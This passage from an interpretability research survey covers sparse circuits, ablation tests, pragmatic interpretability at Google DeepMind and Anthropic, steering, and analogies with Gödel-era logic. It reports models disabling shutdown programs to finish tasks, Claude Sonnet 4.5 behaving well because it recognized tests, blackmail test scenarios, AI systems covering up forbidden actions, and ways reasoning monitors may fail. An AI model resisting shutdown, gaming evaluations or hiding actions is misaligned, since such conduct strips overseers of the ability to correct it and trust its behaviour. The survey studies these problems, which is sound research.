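Gao and colleagues use mean ablation to check that a circuit is faithful. They fix every node outside the circuit at its average over the training data and see whether the model can still do the task. When they instead ablate only the circuit, the model does the task very badly, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

The choice of data for the average matters. If researchers average over prompts for the task itself, the fixed values still carry whatever those prompts have in common, so the circuit gets that information without having to compute it. Averaging over all the training data removes most of that shared information.

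Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. As Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* puts it, an explanation of a network implies that one can swap certain internal values without changing the network's behaviour. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues set out the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. For the quotation circuit, it would work roughly as follows:

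1. The explanation says that one neuron represents only the type of quote. Replace its value with the value it takes in some other text that opens with the same type.
2. The explanation says that nodes outside the circuit don't matter. Replace each of their values with one from a randomly chosen text.
3. Check whether the model still closes the quotation correctly, and repeat with many other texts.

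Mean ablation tests only a weak version of step 2. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 points, and a node outside it adds 3 points on half of all texts and subtracts 3 on the other half. The node's average contribution is 0, so under mean ablation the lead stays at 2 and the circuit passes. Under causal scrubbing the lead becomes either 5 or −1, and the model is wrong half the time. Something in the real model must keep that node from making the answer wrong, and the explanation omits it.

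Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Some circuits pass a version of step 1, but many don't, and in early experiments step 2 alone was much harder to pass than mean ablation. They reply that fixing nodes at unnatural values should usually hurt a circuit's performance, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

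Leo Gao, who led the project, made a broader case for understanding mechanisms in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that started the exchange about what complete understanding means. A model that behaves well in every test may be trustworthy, or it may be scheming (pretending to be trustworthy while pursuing some other goal), and its outputs could be the same in both cases. Gao compares studying outputs to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

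Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it may stop working at any time, like software fixed by changing settings until it ran. Developers who know why a method works can tell which changes would break it. Gao thinks many of the more pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point. One commenter added that if developers train a model against a partial sign of bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the sign. With a fuller understanding, they could correct the cause of the behaviour.

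An aim this distant is useful only if researchers can tell whether they are getting closer. Gao proposes two measurements. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that written explanations predict and see how much worse the model performs, and they can apply causal scrubbing to circuits.

Gao's main example of progress is a comparison with a 2022 study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and they did not try to explain the layers of neurons. Gao says that the sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that their circuits pass a somewhat stricter ablation test. Gao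 admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-2 is an ordinary model and the sparse ones were easier to interpret from the start.

Gao suggests that the next goal be a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the language model OpenAI released in 2018. Researchers might then find patterns that recur throughout the model and use them to build an interpretable GPT-2. So a method that needs far too much compute for today's best models might still lead to one efficient enough to use on them.

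Gao admits that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. They also have little reason to adopt stricter tests that make their results look less impressive. Gao's remedy is for the field to value rigour more, but even then, a test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is better. For now, the progress Gao describes is on the weaker tests, so it matters a great deal whether those can mislead.

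### Small circuits that the model does not use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* showed that a search for circuits can find a small one even for a nonsensical task. Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models. In the nonsensical task, the model has to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

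The search for a circuit chooses which nodes to delete, so the circuit can do something the full model doesn't. Suppose four nodes contribute +5, −4, +3 and −4 to some answer, for a total of 0. If we delete the two negative ones, the remaining circuit favours the answer by 8 points, although the full model doesn't favour it.

Drori also found circuits that did a real task differently from the full model. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the right pronoun, in this case "him", for Leo. Every example used to search for circuits had one male and one female name, so the model could get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. If both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the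 same gender, so it was not simply using the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well enough on the original examples, but many of those circuits followed the second rule.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. The results are stronger evidence against the method of finding circuits than against training sparse models.

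One reply to Drori suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly unnecessary nodes to delete. In the example with four nodes, the adversary would keep the two negative ones, and the false circuit would fail. This resembles the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues used in their proofs. But an unrestricted adversary can also exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit, so the reply recommended some limits on the adversary's choices.

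### Attempts to explain ordinary models

Even a faithful circuit in a sparse model may reveal little about the models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In one test, they gave both models text with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to "single". When they translated this change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker. The team calls these results preliminary.

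Another approach is to train an ordinary model further until it becomes sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with the attention connections in GPT-2. Only about 40–50% of the connections in the new circuits matched those in the original model. This was expected, since the training was meant to reorganize the model's computation, but it means that an explanation of the sparse model is not an explanation of the original.

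Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid retraining by approximating a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. They replaced one matrix in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters) and found circuits with fewer connections than rival methods found. They also replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2, but had to adjust the new weights by further training. Their main test is weaker than the one Gao and colleagues used, because it sets deleted parts to their average values over the task's own prompts.

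Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran the strictest test so far on an ordinary language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs for each token, on average 205. In the test, an adversary may then weaken any combination of the other pieces to do as much damage as possible.

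When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened the other pieces at random, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27% of its original training. The model partly withstood a 20-step adversarial search for the worst combination, but after 160 steps its predictions no longer resembled the original ones. The researchers don't think a good explanation has to survive every attack, because an adversary can exploit noise, but they have not settled how much it should survive.

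### Explanations that hold for one kind of input

Each of these circuits explains what a model does on one kind of input. The quotation circuit explains how the model closes quotations in the test examples, but not what the same neurons do elsewhere. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina explained individual predictions. They trained a model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Eleven neurons were enough to explain why the model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", and the median for 15 other sentences was 12.

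In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for explanations that cover all of a model's training data. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "after verbs of speaking". They then tested the rule on text that the language model had not been shown when writing it. A rule passed if the weight had most of its effect where the rule applied and little effect elsewhere.

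| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| One of Gao and colleagues' sparse models | 15% |
| A sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed. Some of them may need a longer rule or several rules. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

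In a comment on Gao's post, a mathematician asked whether explanations might exist for every region of the data but not for all of it together. In geometry, for example, we can label the points on any short arc of a circle with angles that change smoothly, but labels for the whole circle have to jump from 360 back to 0 somewhere. Similarly, a neuron might have one clear meaning in legal documents and another in poems, with no single account that covers both. Nobody has shown that this happens in networks. If we could always tell which region an input belonged to, the list of local explanations would itself explain the whole model, but it might be far too long to write down.

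To save work, Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse counterpart to a large model for only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request. The circuit for such a behaviour would probably be much larger than the ones they have explained. When Gao announced the paper online (leogao 2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers would also have to collect examples of deception first, and a model might deceive people in a situation unlike any of those examples.

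## Using partial knowledge without a guarantee: Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Gao and colleagues simplified the network until people could explain parts of it completely. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind kept studying the large models people use and gave up on explaining them completely. The team announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It calls the new approach pragmatic interpretability, which means using partial knowledge of a network's internals on chosen problems and judging the work by measured results. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, and neither team offers a theorem about what it leaves unexplained.

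### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its aim

The team had wanted to reverse-engineer whole networks, hoping that a general understanding would eventually help make advanced AI safe. By 2025 it was disappointed with both its own results and those of other researchers. Superposition, self-repair and the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders were all obstacles. Researchers had made some progress with networks that are interpretable from the start, but the team saw no sign that this approach would become cheap enough for the leading models.

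The models had also changed. A circuit in GPT-2 explains how a single pass through the network predicts the next word. A current model working as an agent may write thousands of words of reasoning, run a program, read the result and change its plan. It picks each word partly at random, and everything it writes becomes input to later passes, so an explanation of one pass covers very little of the agent's behavior.

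But the team also had more to study in newer models. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they recognized a test, and in 2025 they could observe this behavior.

The team thinks a network contains some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Nearly all successes so far concern the legible part. The team is willing to leave the tail unexplained, or at most to put a limit on its effects. It doesn't claim that complete understanding is impossible, and it calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several".

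### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any activation into components that people can read. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active components, and this accuracy improved. But nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what lowering it would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled learning little in the first half of 2024.

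The team then asked what an autoencoder could do that a simpler method couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a practical problem, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Labelled examples determine the weights.

Smith and colleagues compared ordinary probes with probes that could use only a few of an autoencoder's components. They expected the autoencoder probes to do better on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe can draw on thousands of numbers, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its examples, while a few meaningful components should capture only what matters.

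They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for a word count. The final test used 3,850 requests from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions.

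| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests |
| One autoencoder component | Could not separate even the training requests |
| About 20 components | Learned the training requests but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Components of an autoencoder trained further on chats | Closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Significantly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests |

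A probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activation, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe on the original activation was combining many related concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the autoencoder failed to find it.

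The autoencoder did help in one way, because its components showed that the harmful and harmless training requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, which may have kept the ordinary probe from learning them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such accidental patterns about as well. They added in a post on that paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well an autoencoder will do on the tasks people care about.

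Other groups had reported poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues did not consider any single failure decisive, since nobody knew which tasks suited autoencoders best, but they worried about how hard it was to find a realistic task on which autoencoders clearly outperformed other methods.

Autoencoders have been more useful for finding things nobody was looking for. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying false answers found components that were active when a prompt named a person or thing the model could recall facts about. By changing these components, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have responded that it didn't know, or give that response to a question it could have answered.

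Nanda concluded that autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what to look for, but that simpler methods work better when researchers can already name the concept they are looking for. His team made autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool.

### Choosing a task and trying the simplest method

The team now starts from a stepping-stone goal, which it calls a North Star. One such goal is that future models should behave the same whether or not they are being tested. Nobody can check this on models that don't exist yet, so the team looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress toward the goal. For this goal, the proxy task is to take a current model that recognizes tests and suppress the effect of that recognition on its behaviour.

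The team then starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. It develops a new method only if these fail.

Sometimes researchers can understand a model's behavior well enough by reading its reasoning and changing its instructions, without looking inside the network. In one experiment, models had to solve a series of mathematics problems and learned that they would be shut down before they had finished. Some disabled the shutdown program, even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". The team read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggested that the model was treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its work. When the team added that the shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini always complied.

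This explains Gemini's behaviour better than that of some other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

For open-ended projects, the team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task to test the findings. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular change to the prompt. If researchers can't find one, the team advises trying something else.

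A proxy task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector tested on models that openly write "I should lie now" may get a perfect score and still miss a model that lies without writing such a statement. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at a task without achieving the goal behind it.

One reader of the post doubted that the natural behaviour of current models was the best proxy for how future models will behave. Researchers can often get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A more capable model may detect that it didn't write those words. The reader suggested training today's models to recognise this technique and seeing which methods still work. Nanda agreed that such models are useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that discoveries made by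 exploring them would carry over to real models.

### A model that recognized its tests

The team's main example of useful partial knowledge comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one set, a series of emails gives the model a chance to blackmail someone. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of misbehaviour was 0%, unexpectedly lower than for earlier models. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much better at recognizing tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

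More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to write. Developers would like a language model to write them cheaply, for instance, but Sonnet 4.5 could recognize text written that way. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead used a method called steering to change the model's internal activity.

The team told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in another that it was talking to a real user, then subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, (3, 5) for the test prompt and (1, 4) for the real-user prompt. The difference, (2, 1), is a rough direction for "this is a test". If the activation during a blackmail scenario is (6, 2), subtracting the difference gives (4, 1), and the model continues from there.

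Subtracting this direction raised the measured rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. Anthropic's researchers had also steered with components from sparse autoencoders, as the researcher Tim Hua describes, but a direction from a single pair of prompts worked best. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognizes tests or decides whether to blackmail someone.

The experiment shows that the 0% was unreliable, and that partial knowledge of a model's internals was enough to reveal this. It does not show that 8% is the right figure. The scenarios are extreme, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The subtracted direction may also have contained something besides the recognition of tests. If it included part of the model's aversion to wrongdoing, subtracting it would cause misbehaviour that the unaltered model would never show. Google DeepMind's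 team did not think this had happened, but considered it important to check.

The result also depends on which direction researchers subtract. Subtracting any one of several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. This may have removed only the remarks and left the model's recognition of the test in place, or it may have removed the recognition too, and the model behaved well anyway. Researchers can't settle this by choosing whichever direction produces the most misbehaviour, because then they would be searching for the result they expect.

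Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that, despite the rise to 8%, the model with its recognition of tests suppressed still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, added that it had improved in tests indistinguishable from real use. Recognition of tests therefore probably explains only part of the improvement.

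Steering also did not make the old tests reliable again. When Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of its tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also recognized tests even when it didn't mention them, and did not trust the model's behaviour in the tests to show what it would do in a real emergency.

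### Anthropic's new horizon

Anthropic's team had wanted to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these together produce behaviour. In the announcement of December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey's main argument for the change was that safety work now needed interpretability.

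One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, the simplest way to monitor it, may stop working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A day before Lindsey's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute also warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

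This also affects Google DeepMind's advice to try the simplest method first. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but that works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. If it stops doing so, researchers who follow the advice will more often end up examining the network's internals.

Another reason is that models have misbehaved outside tests. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in the situation led to the action, and developers have to explain the causes to the public. Lindsey also wants to predict how a training process will affect a model's behaviour, so that developers can avoid some of these problems.

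The team still does basic science, studying how models think and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations. But it now describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, instead of expecting to derive everything from a complete list of components.

### Translating activations into text

Lindsey reported that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving easier than explaining its whole mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one tool for this in May, the natural language autoencoder, which expresses an activation as English text instead of a list of components.

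1. Take an activation from the model under study.
2. A copy of that model writes a description of the activation.
3. A second copy reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation.
4. Training rewards the two copies for making the recreated activation close to the original.

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't recreate the activation accurately, so the first copy learns to include it. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative over training. For example, they mentioned a user's occupation when the conversation only hinted at it.

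Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic had suspected that Haiku 4.5 also recognized tests without saying so, but could not measure this from the model's words.

They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Working without that data makes the test more demanding than an earlier one, in which researchers had to find a model's hidden goal. Google DeepMind points out that those researchers had a data set containing some obviously suspicious documents, so part of their work amounted to a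 clever text search.

The weakness is that nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true. The language model that writes them may add details that aren't in the activation. For instance, an activation might represent "arsenic" and "well water" because a user has asked how to test a well. The description could read "the user wants to poison a well", and the second copy might still recreate the activation fairly accurately from it. Researchers can't trace the false phrase back to a part of the activation, so they have to check it in some other way. A monitor based on such descriptions could raise false alarms or miss a plan that the descriptions left out.

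Anthropic has a second tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good reading from the middle of the network would include "Texas". The lens is based on how small changes in an activation would affect later results, averaged over many places in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activations into groups and largely discarding those that gave poor readings. Their version showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, though they asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

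Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey wrote that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Nanda's case against expecting guarantees

Nanda doesn't think greater reliability will ever amount to certainty. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he argued that people should not expect any field of AI safety to prove that a model isn't deceptive. One reason, Wiblin suggested, is that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, probably far more than they will, the deception could be in the other 10%. It might also look different in a new model from anything they had learned to recognize.

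Nanda thinks interpretability is much better at exposing a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his view that it may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a tool flags 60 of them with no false alarms. Any model it flags is deceptive. But 40 of the 940 models that pass are also deceptive, so passing lowers the chance of deception only from 10% to about 4%. For a new kind of model, we don't know what share of the deceptive ones the tool would catch, so a pass is weaker evidence.

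Nanda therefore wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards. As with the three rare conditions in ARC's example, the chance that all the safeguards fail is the product of their individual failure rates only if they fail independently. A model that recognizes when it is being observed might get past all of them at once.

The post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* objects that this gives up too much. Complete understanding might let us be sure that an AI system was reporting its beliefs honestly, and the post identifies nothing comparable that partial methods could achieve. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break as AI systems change.

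Nanda agrees that partial methods won't provide this assurance, but he sees no current line of research that would give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He thinks making earlier systems safer is reason enough to invest in interpretability. The objection shows that complete understanding would be more valuable if researchers achieved it, but the choice between the two aims also depends on how likely they are to achieve it in time.

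### Does work judged by tasks still produce understanding?

Some critics worry more about the discoveries researchers will stop making than about the missing guarantee. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that it is almost impossible to predict what good the most important breakthroughs will do. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years.

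David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, made a similar case at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacles that Venetian glassmakers sold around 1600. Spectacles were very useful, but Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope and pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he already cared whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text.

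With that correction, the example is closer to Google DeepMind's position, because Galileo had a question and the moons of Jupiter gave him evidence about it. The remaining disagreement is about how soon researchers should expect such evidence and whether the question has to matter for AI safety. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the greatest discoveries and that part of the field should pursue it. But the team thinks researchers already do too much undirected research because they enjoy it, and its members disagree about the right balance.

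Comparisons with simpler methods may also discourage research that would have taught us something. Studying a network's internals usually takes more resources than changing a prompt. If such projects must beat prompting to continue, researchers will drop those that reveal how a network computes something but don't perform better. The team replies that a project meant to explain something must make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong and that can be stated without interpretability terms, but it doesn't have to beat every rival method.

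For example, in one project it supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the original model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model could often carry on correctly. They guessed that it already knew how to backtrack but not when. So they had the original model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The task thus gave evidence for their explanation, which a higher score alone would not have done.

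A successful test can also support the wrong explanation. Nanda gives the example of a method from Bau's group for editing facts in a language model. After the edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even gave directions there, suggesting that the old fact had been replaced. But when later researchers wrote that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit had apparently added a new association strong enough to override the old one without deleting it. This would matter a great deal to a developer who thought they had removed a model's knowledge of biological weapons, because suppressed knowledge is easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

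Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives tasks a smaller role. According to Google DeepMind's post, the team follows an interesting question until the answer becomes clear, and uses a measurable task mainly to check the result. In one project, the researchers spent a month or two exploring what the "assistant" character in a chatbot is, without a precise goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team admits that this project might not have succeeded if it had started from a proxy task. But the team thinks this freedom suits Lindsey's researchers better than most, because they have unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

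Ngo's deeper objection was to relying on methods that nobody can show in advance to be sound. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from partial improvements, and that such work could prevent a catastrophe. He conceded that we might not be able to know in advance that it had succeeded. Ngo thinks this means depending on luck, and he would rather researchers look for principles that would let them know beforehand.

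## Where the comparison with logic holds and where it fails

Some of the logicians' partial results provide the advance assurance that Ngo wants for AI safety. A finitist who has checked Sieg's procedure can rely on it even for proofs that nobody has written yet. No interpretability method provides a comparable guarantee for a modern language model.

### Writers who have cited Gödel

A few writers on AI have compared their subject with Gödel's theorems. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models cannot explain themselves because a complex enough formal system "cannot fully describe itself from within". Gödel instead found a limit on what such a system can prove, and his argument depends on arithmetic being able to describe its own proofs. A language model is not a system of axioms and rules for proving theorems,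 so applying the result to one would take a further argument. Simpson complained in 1988 about writers who cited Gödel against mathematics in general, when the theorem rules out only the most complete version of Hilbert's plan.

Cheng adds that if a larger system explained the model, someone would have to explain the larger system. Gentzen's consistency proof was worth having even though it similarly rests on something that arithmetic cannot prove.

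Cheng's main argument relies on a comparison with expert systems, not on Gödel. Engineers in the 1980s built these programs from rules supplied by human specialists, and the programs were much weaker than language models. Cheng argues that any readable rules that fully described a language model would amount to an expert system, and concludes that no such rules exist. But the failure of expert systems shows only that people could not write good enough rules from what they knew. Researchers might still find better rules by studying a network that already works, as they did with networks that learned modular addition.

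*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the comparison more carefully. It uses Gödel's theorems as a historical analogy for its results about language models, and states that those results neither follow from Gödel's nor match them in scope. Olah's comparison of circuits with axioms is closer to Hilbert than to Gödel, because Olah, like Hilbert, wanted a small trusted part to support claims about the whole.

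None of these writers compares interpretability with the partial results that logicians proved after Gödel, so the comparison that follows, including its pairings, is this report's own interpretation.

### What each case assumes and what it delivers

| Case | Trusted base | What one gets | Has anyone proved that the method works? | Does anyone know its limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction of WKL₀ to PRA | PRA | A PRA proof of every Π⁰₂ sentence that WKL₀ proves | Yes, in PRA | Largely, through reverse mathematics |
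| Gentzen's consistency proof | PRA, and no endless descent below ε₀ | The consistency of first-order arithmetic | Yes, given the assumption | Yes, ε₀ is the exact limit of arithmetic's methods |
| Feferman's system W | First-order arithmetic | Proofs in arithmetic of what W proves about whole numbers | Yes, in PRA | Partly; Feferman only proposed that W covers science |
| Proof mining | Ordinary mathematics | Bounds hidden in existing proofs | Yes, each bound is a theorem | Partly; some sequences have no computable rate |
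| Compact proofs | Ordinary mathematics and a computer's calculations | A lower bound on a small network's accuracy | Yes, leaving rounding aside | No |
| ARC's estimates | Independence, until someone finds a connection | An estimate of a network's average output | Only for wide random networks | No |
| Circuits in sparse models | Ablation tests | An account of one simple behaviour | No, the evidence is experimental | No |
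| Pragmatic interpretability | Measured results on chosen tasks | Better performance on those tasks | No, the evidence is experimental | No |

In the logical cases, two people who disagree about the trusted base can point to the axiom they disagree about. This is also nearly true of compact proofs. With circuits, the disputed assumption is harder to identify. For example, someone who accepts a circuit because it passed a mean-ablation test assumes that fixing the rest of the model at its average activations hides nothing important, but papers rarely state this as an assumption.

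Feferman required the trusted base to prove that a reduction always works. Ladner and Althoff give an example of what can go wrong without such a check. A tool for reading a network could report the same harmless features for every input. Its readings would not change when someone reworded a sentence, but they would have nothing to do with the network. Ladner and Althoff therefore also prove a bound on how far the tool's computation departs from the network's, though so far only for one layer at a time.

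### Simpson, Gentzen and Kreisel in interpretability

Compact proofs are the closest match to Simpson's partial realization, because they keep the standard of proof but apply it only to very small networks. Neel Somani proposes a similar aim for larger networks in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is to prove exact guarantees for a specified set of inputs, such as that a certain circuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on any of them. Somani rejects the aim of proving that a model will never produce harmful output. The match with Simpson is loose because he estimated that his method covered 85% of existing mathematics, while the proofs about networks cover almost none of the networks that people use.

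To justify the theorem on differential equations, Simpson had to find a harder proof that used weaker axioms. Gao and colleagues similarly had to train a sparse network, with far fewer connections, to get something they could explain, which took much more compute. But while Simpson proved the same theorem, Gao and colleagues explained a different network, whose circuits may not exist in the original.

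ARC's presumption of independence corresponds only loosely to Gentzen's extra assumption, because ARC expects its presumption to fail in some cases. Gentzen also got the proof of consistency he was looking for, whereas ARC gets an estimate.

Kreisel asked what a proof could teach us beyond the truth of its theorem, and Nanda's team similarly asks what partial knowledge of a network is good for. Both approaches have had practical successes. But Kreisel could safely set aside Hilbert's question of whether arithmetic is consistent, because few mathematicians seriously doubted that it was. Nanda's team can't safely set aside the question of whether a model is deceptive. The bounds that Kohlenbach extracts from proofs are also theorems, which gives them a certainty that a good score on a proxy task lacks.

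### How much explanation does a guarantee require?

Reverse mathematics can show exactly which axioms a theorem needs, as it did for the theorem on differential equations. Nobody has proved a comparable result about a network, for example that any proof establishing 95% accuracy in fewer than 30 million operations has to use the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers.

Compact proofs supply one half of the comparison with logic. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, knowing about its three paths and that order is unimportant was enough to prove an accuracy of 95.31%. Using more of the explanation gave shorter proofs with weaker bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a good explanation as one that improves this trade-off, allowing a better bound at the same proof length or the same bound with a shorter proof.

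These results show that knowing certain facts about the network is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Someone might still find a much shorter proof of 95% accuracy, perhaps using a fact about the network that nobody has noticed. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies but did not rule out others, and they call the relation between understanding and proof length a suggestive correlation.

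Yip and colleagues aim for proofs whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights, because they regard this as the shortest possible in general. A proof that doesn't use a weight's value has to be correct whatever that value is, so if changing the weight could ruin the network, the proof must use it. This sets a minimum length for the proof, but it doesn't determine what the proof has to explain.

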